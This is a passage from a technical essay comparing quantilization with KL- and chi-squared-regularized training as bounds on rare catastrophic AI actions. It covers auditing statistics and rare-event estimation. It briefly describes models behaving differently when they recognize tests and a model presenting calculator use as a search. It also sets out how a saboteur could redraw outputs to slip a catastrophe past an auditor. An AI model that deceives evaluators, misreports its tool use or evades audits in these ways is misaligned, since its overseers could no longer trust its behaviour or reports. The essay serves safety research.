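If the base distribution has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a costly action, a 0.01-quantilizer has at most a one-in-10-million chance. An auditor needs 30 million clean draws from the quantilizer to support that limit, and 3 billion from the base distribution to support the one-in-a-billion figure. A million clean decisions are compatible with an expected cost thirty times the guaranteed limit, even though they would look like an excellent safety record.

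Even these figures are optimistic, because the last column assumes that no action can cost more than 1,000,000. If some equally rare action could cost a billion, 30 million clean draws would still be consistent with an expected cost of 100. If the cost has no upper limit, no number of clean draws can bound its expected value.

Averaging the observed costs doesn't help either. Suppose the catastrophe has a probability of one in ten million, so the true expected cost is 0.1. An auditor who averages over a million draws will get zero about 90% of the time. The rest of the time, the average will be 1 or more, at least ten times the true value. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true value would take about a billion draws.

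The rule also assumes that the test draws come from the distribution the system will have in use. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had another model paraphrase harmful requests and found that an innocent change of wording could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. A long series of tests on the first wording with no harmful answers would have provided almost no evidence about the second.

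Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified almost 100% of conversations from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real traffic. OpenAI's remedy is to take recent conversations with real users, remove the old model's last response and have the new model write another. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of these conversations as tests.

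*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) comes about as close to deployment conditions as any pre-release study has, and it shows how far direct sampling can reach. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations, but OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later measured 35.2. Most of that error arose because the simulation reproduced the production environment imperfectly, which better engineering may fix. But a 21-fold error on an event this common is a bad sign for estimating rates of one in ten million.

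Finally, we can count a draw as harmless only if someone would have noticed any harm in it. The automated judges in these studies make mistakes, and Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) observe in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* that some harms are provably undetectable from the output alone.

### Estimating rare outputs without waiting for them

The rule of three applies to an auditor who waits for the event to happen. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) estimates that this takes around a million samples for an event with a probability of one in 100,000, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes direct sampling as infeasible for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Much of the recent work is therefore on learning about rare outputs from far fewer samples, and it is the best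 reply to the pessimism above.

The main technique is *importance sampling*. An auditor alters the model so that it misbehaves often, samples from the altered version, and corrects for the alteration by giving each harmful output the weight

probability under the original model / probability under the altered model.

If the alteration made a particular harmful text a thousand times as likely, each appearance of that text counts as a thousandth of an event. Averaging these weights over all samples, with harmless outputs counted as zero, gives an unbiased estimate of the original probability of harmful output.

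Angell and colleagues alter the model by adding a vector to its internal activations that pushes it toward harmful answers. They can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, and overall they need 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. Their tests on 313 harmful requests show why such estimates are useful. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when they sampled one answer to each, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% when they sampled 10,000.

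Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, change the model's weights instead and estimate the probabilities of events as rare as one in a billion. They tested the method on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently, in models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For the rarest events in their most verifiable setting, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, including the training of the altered model. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of estimates for events below one in ten million were within about 1.2 orders of magnitude of the true probability. That is precise enough to distinguish one in a billion from one in a million, but not to check whether a ratio is 100 or 300.

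The main danger is that the altered model may favor some routes to the harm and neglect others. If a neglected route is common under the original model, it has a very large weight but almost never appears in the sample. The estimate is then usually far too low, and the auditor sees no sign of the error. Importance sampling is therefore itself vulnerable to uncapped probability ratios.

Other methods don't need the model's probabilities. RareTrap, by Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, requires only prompts and responses. It breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones, much as one could estimate the chance of a one-in-a-million event from six successive steps that each have a one-in-ten chance. This works if severity comes in degrees, so that the search can measure progress toward the event. Many catastrophes don't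 come in degrees, unlike the excessively long and repetitive responses measured in the experiments. The prompts also came from an artificial distribution, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates in deployment.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how likely each test query is to elicit a bad response, fit a curve to the ten highest probabilities, and extrapolate it to the larger number of queries expected in deployment. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. They assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution.

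For quantilization, these methods are most useful for refuting the cap early. An auditor who can name a harm can estimate its probability under both the system and the base distribution. If the system's probability clearly exceeds 1/q times the base's, the cap is broken, and the auditor can find this out without waiting for the harm to occur. An estimate well below that limit supports the bound for that harm. But the bound covers every non-negative cost, including harms nobody has thought to name, which no list of tested events can cover. The two methods that use importance sampling also need access to the model's internals, so their evidence is not purely behavioral.

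### What would establish the bound

The most direct evidence is the code that does the sampling. For best-of-n, an auditor only has to confirm that the program draws n independent samples from the base and returns one of them. The cap of n then follows, whatever the scores are. Such checks can sometimes be automated. Gorla and colleagues mention CheckDP, a tool that takes a program's source code and its claimed level of differential privacy and produces either a proof or a counterexample.

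A quantilizer must also actually choose its actions at random. If a program restarts its random number generator from the same seed every time, it will always return the same action in the same situation. That action then has probability 1 and its ratio is 1/π₀(a), even if the code looks like a standard quantilizer. An ordinary pseudorandom generator is enough if the seed is chosen independently of the actions it leads to.

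An auditor who can compute both π(a) and π₀(a) can check the ratio of every logged action without having to recognize harm. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*, a forum post, estimates the logarithm of the cap in this way, by sampling from the policy and taking the largest ratio found. This check can still miss rare violations. If a million logged actions all respect the cap, the rule of three implies, at 95% confidence, that the actions that exceed it have a combined probability of at most about 3 in a million. If each of those actions could cost 1,000,000, they could still add 3 to the expected hidden cost.

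All of this only bounds the quantilizer's expected cost at a multiple of the base's, so the auditor also needs evidence about the base. If the base's expected hidden cost is 1 rather than 0.001, even a flawless 0.01-quantilizer may have an expected cost of 100. As the table above shows, counting clean actions alone is unlikely to provide this evidence. Some of it has to come from understanding why the trusted people avoid the action, as with the engineer who could open the dam's gates but has strong reasons not to.

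An audit can get all of this right and still miss how people select among the sampler's outputs. Suppose someone runs a q-quantilizer up to m times and keeps the result they like best. A user might press "regenerate" until a plan looks attractive, or a programmer's script might retry until a plan passes some test. By the union bound, this makes an action at most m times as likely as in a single run, so the cap on its probability relative to the base distribution loosens from 1/q to m/q. Every result is still an action the quantilizer could have produced in a single run. If there is no limit on redraws, the person can wait for one particular action a, and no cap below 1/π₀(a) holds.

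In practice, the increase in an action's probability can come close to the worst-case factor of m. Keeping the best of m draws is best-of-n sampling with the quantilizer as its base, so improbable actions at the top of the person's ranking become almost m times as likely. Consensus sampling, a method that combines several models, limits its number of rounds for the same reason. Redrawing to avoid harm will often reduce it, but the guarantee for every possible cost still loosens, because the filter may select for a harm it doesn't detect.

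Redrawing can be almost impossible to detect from the actions alone. Suppose a saboteur runs the 0.01-quantilizer 20 times and returns the catastrophic action if it appears and the first result otherwise. If the catastrophic action has a probability of one in ten million per run, redrawing raises its probability to about two in a million and the expected hidden cost from 0.1 to 2. In a million decisions, only about two differ from what an honest run would have produced. The sampling code, random number generator and base distribution are unchanged, so an auditor needs a record of the discarded draws to detect the redrawing.

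## The case for KL-regularized reinforcement learning as an approximation

The strongest argument that a KL penalty approximates quantilization is that the exact solution to the training objective also caps the probability ratio, under one condition on the rewards. This solution describes how a perfectly trained model would act. We rely on it because the best evidence for a cap is the rule that generates a system's actions, and nobody writes down such a rule for a language model trained with a KL penalty, since training adjusts billions of parameters at once.

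### The policy that perfect training would reach

Training maximizes expected proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base. Consider the policy

π\*(a) = π₀(a) · exp(U(a)/β) / Z,

where U(a) is the proxy reward of action a, and Z is the sum of π₀(a) · exp(U(a)/β) over all actions, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives U(a) = β log[π\*(a)/π₀(a)] + β log Z. If we substitute this for U in the objective, most of the terms cancel:

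E[U(π)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*).

The policy π appears only in the last term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only for identical distributions, so the objective is highest when π equals π\*. π\* is called an *exponential tilt* of the base because the formula multiplies each base probability by an exponential of the corresponding reward.

For the office assistant with β = 36.3, the tilt compares with the 0.2-quantilizer as follows:

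| Action | Proxy utility | Base probability | exp(U/β) | Tilted probability | Ratio | Quantilizer's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut off the ventilation | 90 | 0.01 | 11.9 | 0.050 | 5.0 | 5 |
| Replace the lamps | 60 | 0.09 | 5.2 | 0.197 | 2.2 | 5 |
| Turn down the heating at night | 40 | 0.30 | 3.0 | 0.378 | 1.26 | 1.25 |
| Switch supplier | 40 | 0.10 | 3.0 | 0.126 | 1.26 | 1.25 |
| Put up reminder notices | 10 | 0.30 | 1.3 | 0.165 | 0.55 | 0 |
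| Commission another audit | 0 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.084 | 0.42 | 0 |

Both policies shut off the ventilation 5% of the time, so both have an expected hidden cost of 10. The tilt is smoother but has a lower expected proxy utility, 38.1 compared with 51.5. The order reverses if we hold the KL divergence equal instead. The quantilizer's divergence is 0.92 nats, and the tilt with the same divergence (at β = 16.4) has an expected proxy utility of 54.7, the highest that any policy can have at that divergence. But this tilt makes shutting off the ventilation 21 times as likely as it is under the base distribution. The quantilizer is optimal when distance is measured instead by the largest factor by which a policy raises any action's probability.

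Like a quantilizer, the tilted policy gives zero probability to any action that has zero probability under the base. Each also has a single parameter, β for the tilted policy, that moves it from imitation to optimization. When β is very large, every factor exp(U/β) is close to 1 and the tilted policy is close to the base. As β approaches zero, the probability concentrates on the highest-scoring actions that the base can produce. Both policies choose at random, and designers can construct either without knowing anything about the hidden cost.

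### Both policies condition the base on evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, note that without the KL penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text. They call this *distribution collapse* and point out that it would occur even with a perfect reward function, and that a language model that can write only one text is useless however good the text is. In practice, developers observe it as a loss of fluency and variety.

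With the penalty, the optimum π\* is the posterior that Bayes' rule gives when the base is the prior and the evidence is an imagined observation that the text is "optimal". The probability of that observation for each text is the exponential of the text's reward, after shifting the rewards so that none is positive. For example, if the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β = 1, then π\* is the base model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that the strength of the penalty controls the size of the update, and that having no penalty amounts to an infinite update.

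Quantilization is the same kind of update. Korbak and colleagues also consider yes-or-no preferences, such as a rule that a chatbot must never curse. The target distribution then drops the texts that break the rule and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If the rule is that an action must score in the top fraction q, this target is the q-quantilizer, apart from ties at the cutoff.

The cap follows from Bayes' rule in both cases. Let L(a) be the probability of the evidence given action a, and let P be the evidence's overall probability under the base. The updated probability of a is π₀(a) · L(a)/P. Since L(a) is at most 1, no action can become more than 1/P times as likely. For the quantilizer, P is q. For the tilt, L(a) is exp((U(a) − R)/β), where R is the highest possible reward, and P is the average of L(a) under the base. In the table above, P is 0.20, so the cap is 5.

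If a proxy reward overstates the value of a harmful text, conditioning on that reward makes the text more likely, because Bayes' rule does not correct for misleading evidence. The cap still holds, because it doesn't depend on the reward's accuracy.

### Bounded rewards give the penalty a cap

A developer who wants to rely on this needs to know how small P can be. If all rewards lie between 0 and R, then L(a) is never below exp(−R/β), and neither is its average. Therefore

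π\*(a) ≤ exp(R/β) · π₀(a).

A quantilizer with q = exp(−R/β) has this cap, so by the same argument the expected hidden cost is at most exp(R/β) times the base distribution's for every non-negative cost function. The Apple study *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) uses the same bound for rewards between −B and B, where it becomes exp(2B/β).

How much this is worth depends heavily on β. For R = 1, with the base's expected hidden cost at 0.001 as in the one-in-a-billion example:

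| β | Largest possible ratio | Equivalent q | Limit on expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.14 | 0.0074 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.0067 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 0.000045 | 22 |
| 0.05 | 490 million | 0.000000002 | 490,000 |

At β = 0.2, the guarantee is about as good as that of a 0.01-quantilizer, but at β = 0.05 it is nearly worthless. For example, if a catastrophic action has a base probability of one in a billion and scores 1 while every other action scores 0, the optimal policy at β = 0.05 chooses it about one time in three. In Bayesian terms, the action's prior log-odds are about −20.7 nats, and its reward adds 20 nats of evidence.

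To match the cap of a q-quantilizer, β must be at least R/log(1/q). For a cap of 100 and rewards up to 1, that is 0.217. Only the ratio R/β matters, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, and we can't judge safety from β without knowing the scale of the rewards. Kwa and colleagues describe it as common for developers to adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target. Developers who do this don't know in advance what cap they will get.

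The bound is often loose because it has to hold even for a base whose actions nearly all score zero. If the base's average reward is m, then Z is at least exp(m/β) because the exponential function is convex, and the cap falls to exp((R − m)/β). At β = 0.05, a base that averages 0.5 out of 1 has a cap of 22,000 instead of 490 million.

When the cap is small enough to be useful, a system can also sample directly from the ideal policy without training. It draws an action from the base, accepts it with probability exp((U(a) − R)/β), and otherwise draws again. The accepted actions follow π\* exactly, and the average number of draws is 1/P, which is at most about 148 when β = 0.2 and R = 1. An auditor could check this procedure much as they would check best-of-n.

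If rewards have no upper limit, exp(R/β) is infinite and this argument gives no cap. Designers can restore the cap by clipping the rewards. If they don't, the remaining protection depends on the tails of the reward error distribution.

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, offer a guarantee that doesn't need bounded rewards. They interpret the penalty as insurance against an imagined adversary who subtracts an amount d(a) from the reward of each action, where d(a) can also be negative. As long as the base's average of exp(d(a)/β) is at most 1, the policy's expected reward after these changes is at least its penalized objective before them. A hidden cost c never raises a reward, so it satisfies the condition only after we shift it down by a constant. Doing this gives, for any policy π,

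expected hidden cost ≤ β · KL(π ‖ π₀) + β log Σ π₀(a) · exp(c(a)/β).

This bound is the closest equivalent to Taylor's theorem for the KL penalty itself, but it requires designers to know the exponential average of the cost under the base instead of the plain average. This makes little difference for moderate harms. A harm of size 10β with a probability of one in a million adds only about 0.02β to the bound. But in the one-in-a-billion example at β = 0.2, the last term is 999,996, so the bound allows almost the full cost of the catastrophe. For very large, rare harms, the case for the penalty therefore depends on bounded rewards.

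### Why not limit total variation instead

Cohen and colleagues prove that *total variation*, a simpler measure of distance, would be a much worse choice than KL divergence for keeping a policy close to the base distribution. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any set of actions. If a policy maximizes expected proxy utility within a total-variation limit, then any action it takes more often than the base does must be optimal according to the proxy. This holds even if the base is a perfectly trustworthy demonstrator.

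Moving 1% of the probability uses up the same amount of total variation wherever the 1% goes, so the best policy moves all of it to the top-scoring action. In the office, only shutting off the ventilation would become more likely, whereas the tilt in the table raises the probability of four of the six actions. A total variation limit of 0.01 would let a policy choose the one-in-a-billion catastrophe 1% of the time if it scored highest, for an expected hidden cost of 10,000. The policy could do the same with an action the base never takes.

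Cohen and colleagues prefer KL divergence because any finite limit on it rules out actions that have zero probability under the base distribution. The theorem doesn't establish how much harm improbable actions could cause under a fixed KL limit.

### What the optimum gains, and what errors in the proxy cost

Monteiro Paes and colleagues work out exactly how much reward the ideal policy gains. The formula for π\* makes U(a) equal to β times the log of the ratio, plus a constant. If we average this over π\*'s actions, then over the base's, and subtract, the constant disappears:

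gain in expected reward = β · [KL(π\* ‖ π₀) + KL(π₀ ‖ π\*)].

The sum in brackets is the *Jeffreys divergence*. For the office table, it is 0.180 + 0.174. Multiplying it by 36.3 gives 12.8, the difference between 38.1 and the manager's 25.3.

Earlier researchers had observed that reward grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, and Korbak and colleagues list this pattern among the things the Bayesian reading had yet to explain. Monteiro Paes and colleagues say their formula disproves it as a general law. They are right, but the pattern does hold when rewards under the base are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The tilt then raises the average reward by σ²/β at a divergence of σ²/(2β²), so the gain is exactly σ√(2 · KL).

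The gain in expected reward can also be written as the covariance, under the base distribution, between the reward and the probability ratio. The same form works for any quantity, including the hidden cost, so expected hidden cost rises only to the extent that harmful actions have high ratios. Developers can estimate the gain in reward this way before any training, from about a thousand base samples per prompt. They can't estimate the cost of a one-in-a-billion action this way, because the action won't be in the sample.

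The study then compares training on the true reward with training on a proxy. The loss in true reward depends on exp(error/β), where the error is the proxy's reward for a response minus its true reward. An error that is the same for every response has no effect, because it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. What matters is how much the error varies between responses, and a smaller β magnifies this variation exponentially. For bounded rewards, the loss is at most

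(W/β) · (standard deviation of the true reward) · (root-mean-square error of the proxy),

with the last two factors measured under the base. W is the largest possible ratio, which brings back exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.2, W/β is 742. If the true reward has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the proxy a typical error of 0.01, the bound allows a loss of 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. So the formula shows which way the loss can grow but is too loose to certify a real system.

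In one of the study's examples, raters compare helpful answers only with other helpful answers, and refusals only with other refusals. A reward model trained on these comparisons can fit all of them perfectly and still overstate the reward for every helpful answer by any amount M while understating the reward for every refusal by the same amount. At β = 0.2, an M of 0.5 multiplies the odds of a helpful answer over a refusal by 148.

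Averaging n independently trained reward models reduces the loss in proportion to 1/√n, provided that their errors cancel on average. The study lists this assumption as a limitation. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that all the models share, such as the omission of a harm that no rater was asked to consider, and quantilization is meant for errors of this kind.

### Trained models fall short of the optimum

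So far the argument has concerned a policy that perfect training would reach. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also tested how close real methods come. They estimated the highest reward gain possible at each KL divergence from 10,000 base samples per prompt, and compared this frontier with best-of-n and two widely used training algorithms. *PPO* (proximal policy optimization) changes the policy in small, limited steps. *GRPO* (group relative policy optimization) samples a group of responses to each prompt and rewards each one according to how it compares with the others. One task was to give safe answers to harmful prompts, with a 7-billion-parameter model, and the other was to summarize Reddit posts, with a 1-billion-parameter model. The highest gains within the range of divergences they measured were:

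| Method | Safety | Summarization |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical limit | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-n | 2.722 | 0.385 |
| GRPO, best run | 2.117 | 0.282 |
| PPO, best run | 2.084 | 0.214 |

Best-of-n stayed on or near the frontier at every divergence. At the highest divergences, this agreement is partly an artifact of how the frontier was estimated. An estimate from 10,000 samples can't reach a divergence above log 10,000, or 9.2 nats, and near that limit the estimated optimum is the best of the 10,000 samples. The agreement is stronger evidence at lower divergences, where a thousand samples already give almost the same curve. PPO and GRPO remained well below the frontier throughout, even after 13 to 15 runs of each algorithm on each task with different settings.

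A model below the frontier isn't necessarily safer because it has optimized less. It earns less reward than the ideal policy at the same divergence from the base. Some of its divergence comes from changes that the reward doesn't explain, and the formula for π\* doesn't limit where those changes fall.

A policy trained very close to the optimum π\* can still far exceed π\*'s cap on expected hidden cost. The identity used to derive π\* implies that a policy's shortfall in the penalized objective is exactly β · KL(π ‖ π\*). If β = 0.2 and R = 1, π\* chooses the one-in-a-billion catastrophe at most 1.5 times in ten million. Suppose the trained policy matches π\* except that it chooses the catastrophe one time in a thousand. Its KL divergence from π\* is only 0.008 nats, so its objective is lower by less than 0.002, which no developer would notice. But its expected hidden cost is 1,000, when the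 cap would have limited it to 0.15.

The settings in these experiments also gave even the ideal policy very little protection. On the safety task, β never exceeded 0.05, and for at least some prompts the best response scored 2.7 or more above the base's average, so the formula permits ratios above 10²³. Cohen and colleagues report that in their PPO experiments, a fixed penalty had almost no effect once the system found a sufficiently rewarding strategy, and a penalty large enough to prevent this kept the system from learning.

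GRPO may also have a different target from the exponential tilt. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that the policy it would converge to differs because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group and its penalty acts like the KL divergence in the reverse direction. For a question with two possible answers and very large groups, the higher-scoring answer ends up with a probability of at least 1/(1 + β²), no matter how rare it was under the base or how small its advantage in reward. At β = 0.2 that is 96%, so bounding the rewards does not limit how much a rare answer's probability can grow. In practice, groups are small, so an answer with a probability of one in a billion would almost never be sampled and reinforced. The paper also shows that the target matches that of standard RLHF if the penalty is corrected to measure the usual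 KL divergence and rewards are no longer divided by the standard deviation.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) is more favorable to GRPO. It proves that when rewards only mark answers right or wrong, an idealized training method with a KL penalty follows an exponential tilt exactly. GRPO stays close to some tilt if the rescaling by the standard deviation doesn't vary much during training. The two results are compatible, because that tilt can have a different β from the one used in training. In the two-answer example, raising an answer's probability from one in a billion to 96% corresponds to a tilt with β = 0.042, not 0.2. The proof also measures closeness in total variation, which can be tiny even when a policy takes a one-in-a-billion action thousands of times too often.

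## Is limiting the average departure from the base enough?

Trained models do not reach the ideal policy, so its cap does not apply to them. Developers can still measure how far a trained model has diverged from the base. But a model whose KL divergence from the base is no greater than a 0.01-quantilizer's may be able to do vastly more harm than the quantilizer.

### How much harm fits within a quantilizer's divergence

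Leaving ties aside, every action that a 0.01-quantilizer takes is 100 times as likely as it is under the base. The average logarithm of the ratio is therefore ln 100, or 4.6 nats. Another measure, the *chi-squared divergence*, averages the ratio itself over the policy's own actions and subtracts 1:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a) · [π(a)/π₀(a)] − 1.

For the quantilizer this is 99. (Some papers halve it.)

Now consider all the policies that stay within each limit, and find the one that takes the one-in-a-billion catastrophe most often. It gives the catastrophe some probability p and scales down every other action in proportion, because any other arrangement would use up divergence without adding harm. Leaving out negligible terms, the results are:

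| Limit | Condition on p | Largest p | Ratio | Expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio at most 100 | p ≤ 100 · 10⁻⁹ | 0.0000001 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Chi-squared at most 99 | p²/10⁻⁹ ≤ 99 | 0.000315 | 315,000 | 315 |
| KL at most 4.6 nats | p · ln(p/10⁻⁹) + (1 − p) · ln(1 − p) ≤ 4.6 | 0.249 | 249 million | 249,000 |

The quantilizer only just meets all three limits, yet the KL limit permits about 2.5 million times as much expected harm as the ratio cap. Most of this difference comes from the logarithm in the KL divergence. If an action has a one-in-a-billion chance under the base distribution, a policy that always takes it has a divergence of only 20.7 nats, and a policy that takes it a quarter of the time has only about a quarter of that.

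Lowering the KL limit doesn't solve the problem. To guarantee an expected cost of at most 0.1, the developer would have to keep the divergence below 0.0000004 nats. If rewards under the base are normally distributed, a policy within that limit can raise its average proxy reward by less than a thousandth of a standard deviation, while the 0.01-quantilizer raises it by 2.7 standard deviations.

### What designers must know about the cost

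With a ratio cap, the expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times the base's. Designers need to know only the mean cost under the base.

Under a chi-squared limit they also need its variance. The increase in expected cost is the covariance, under the base, between the cost and the probability ratio. By the *Cauchy–Schwarz inequality*, a covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of the ratio is √χ². So

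expected hidden cost ≤ base's expected cost + √χ² · (standard deviation of the cost).

In the running example the cost has a standard deviation of 31.6. Multiplying by √99 gives the 315 in the table.

For KL divergence, the corresponding result is the *Donsker–Varadhan inequality*. It gives the same bound as Brekelmans and colleagues' imaginary adversary, combining the KL divergence with an exponential average of the cost, except that designers can replace the training coefficient β with whichever positive number makes the bound lowest. In the example that number is about 51,000, which gives a bound of 249,000. No proof could lower this bound, because the worst policy reaches it exactly.

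The KL bound is finite only if the cost has a finite *exponential moment*, meaning that the average of exp(t · cost) under the base is finite for some positive t. Suppose the probability that the cost exceeds x falls like 1/x³. The cost then has a finite mean and variance but no finite exponential moment, so even a tiny KL limit allows an arbitrarily large expected cost. If the probability falls like 1/x^1.5, the variance is also infinite, and only the ratio cap still bounds the expected cost.

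One could reply that real harms have some maximum size, which makes all these quantities finite. They can still be enormous. The harms below all have the same expected cost under the base, 0.001, but differ in how rare and severe they are:

| Base probability | Cost | Worst case, ratio ≤ 100 | Worst case, χ² ≤ 99 | Worst case, KL ≤ 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 1 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
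| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 381 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 million | 0.1 | 315 | 249,000 |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 billion | 0.1 | 9,950 | 184 million |

For common, mild harms, a KL budget is nearly as good as a ratio cap. It fails for rare and severe ones.

### Training does not look for the worst policy

The worst policies in these tables maximize harm, which nobody trains a model to do. Training optimizes for proxy reward, so a model will use its KL budget to make the catastrophe more likely only if doing so increases that reward.

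How strongly would the proxy have to favor it? Suppose the catastrophe scores u above every other action, and the others all tie. The penalized optimum then multiplies the odds of the catastrophe by exp(u/β):

| u/β | Probability of catastrophe | Expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00000015 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.000022 | 22 |
| 15 | 0.0033 | 3,260 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 327,000 |
| 20.72 | 0.50 | 500,000 |
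| 25 | 0.99 | 986,000 |

The 0.01-quantilizer has an expected cost of 0.1 in every row because it uses utilities only to rank actions. Once the catastrophe ranks highest, a larger u doesn't change the ranking.

The penalty does better in a test where scores vary. Here the scores of ordinary responses are normally distributed under the base, and β is set so that the optimum's divergence is 4.6 nats. If the catastrophe has an average score, the penalized policy takes it only a hundredth as often as the base does. The policy exceeds the quantilizer's limit of one in ten million only if the catastrophe scores more than three standard deviations above the average. If it scores six standard deviations above the average, a level that only about one in a billion ordinary responses exceed, the policy takes it about 8 times in 10,000, for an expected cost of about 800.

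So the reply has force, since 800 is far below 249,000. But 800 is still 8,000 times what the quantilizer allows, and the average proxy score is only 0.4 standard deviations higher in return. The reply also depends on how the proxy scores an action whose harm the designers failed to foresee. They may have good reasons to expect an unremarkable score, but those reasons have to come from something other than the penalty.

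### Agents that settle on one action

One of the agents that Carey criticizes for always picking a single action maximizes the reward plus a multiple of the action's log-probability under the base:

U(a) + λ · log π₀(a).

The formula is printed with a minus sign, which would reward the agent for choosing improbable actions, but the argument clearly requires a plus. With a plus sign and λ = 36.3, turning down the heating has the highest total in the office example, −3.7, followed by the lamps at −27.4, so the agent turns down the heating every time. With the minus sign, it would always shut off the ventilation.

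Turning down the heating is harmless, and its ratio is only 3.3 because the manager often does it anyway. But the agent's choice depends on how finely someone divides the options. If someone split this one into thirty slightly different thermostat schedules, each with a probability of 0.01, each schedule would total −127, and the agent would replace the lamps every time instead, at a ratio of 11.

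This looks like an objection to KL-regularized training, since the KL penalty also includes log π₀. However, expanding the KL objective gives

E[U(a) + β · log π₀(a)] + β · (entropy of π),

where *entropy* is the average of −log π(a) and measures how spread out the policy is. Carey's agent lacks this last term. Without it the objective is a plain average, which an agent maximizes by always taking the best action. With it, the optimum is the exponential tilt, which chooses at random. Carey's objection therefore doesn't apply to the true KL objective. It does apply if someone trains a policy with the full penalty and then always uses its most probable response, because the tilt's most probable action is exactly the one that Carey's agent would choose.

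Both versions exist as methods for choosing among n samples from a language model. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method that scores each sample by its reward minus a KL penalty and returns the best one. The KL divergence of a policy that always returns one response is −log π₀ of that response, so this method is Carey's agent with the right sign. The paper's own version samples from the optimal random policy instead, so the adversary guarantee of Brekelmans and colleagues can be applied to it.

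Ichihara and colleagues also study a penalty based on *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn the base distribution into the policy's. Distance here means difference in meaning, so the penalty for making a rare text more likely is small if common texts mean nearly the same thing as it does. This protects against hidden costs that change gradually with meaning, but not against a harmful command that differs from a safe one by a single digit. In their experiments, a much simpler method based on sentence length did as well as the earlier regularized methods or better. A rule about length can't limit the probability of a rare harmful action, so its success doesn't show that the tests measured that kind of protection.

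### A chi-squared penalty restores the cap

A policy with a chi-squared divergence of 99 from the base can have an expected cost of 315 in the running example. But the policy that maximizes reward minus a chi-squared *penalty* does much better, provided that rewards are bounded. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) explains why. With a KL penalty, the marginal penalty for making an action more likely grows with the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the base, so a reward advantage of R can raise that ratio to exp(R/β). The marginal penalty grows with the ratio itself when the penalty is chi-squared, so the same advantage can raise the ratio to at most about 1 + R/β.

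For rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, the cap is 490 million with the KL penalty and 21 with the chi-squared penalty (in the halved form these papers use). At β = 0.01, the chi-squared cap is 101, close to the cap of 100 that a 0.01-quantilizer guarantees.

The chi-squared penalty also penalizes small training errors more heavily. In the earlier example, a trained policy matched the KL optimum except that it caused the catastrophe one time in a thousand, which lowered its objective by less than 0.002. With a chi-squared penalty at β = 0.01, the same mistake lowers the objective by about 5, where rewards range from 0 to 1. A developer who notices only shortfalls of 0.002 or more could still miss a catastrophe probability of about 2 in 100,000 with this penalty. The expected cost would then be about 20, well above the ideal policy's 0.1 but far below the 1,000 allowed under the KL penalty.

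Huang and colleagues give a small example of the difference. The base takes an action with a reward of 0.5 half the time, and each of two other actions one time in 2,000. One of these has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but the preference data happen to include neither, and the reward model confuses them. At β = 0.072, the KL optimum takes the zero-reward action about 50% of the time. A policy with their penalty, which combines chi-squared and KL, takes it less than 1% of the time. A larger β would prevent the mistake under KL too, but the policy would then learn little from correct rewards.

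They turned this into a training method by changing one line of *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO aims at the same exponential tilt as RLHF. Both methods trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4o compared the results with a baseline:

| β | Passes through the data | Win rate, chi-squared version | Win rate, DPO |
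|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
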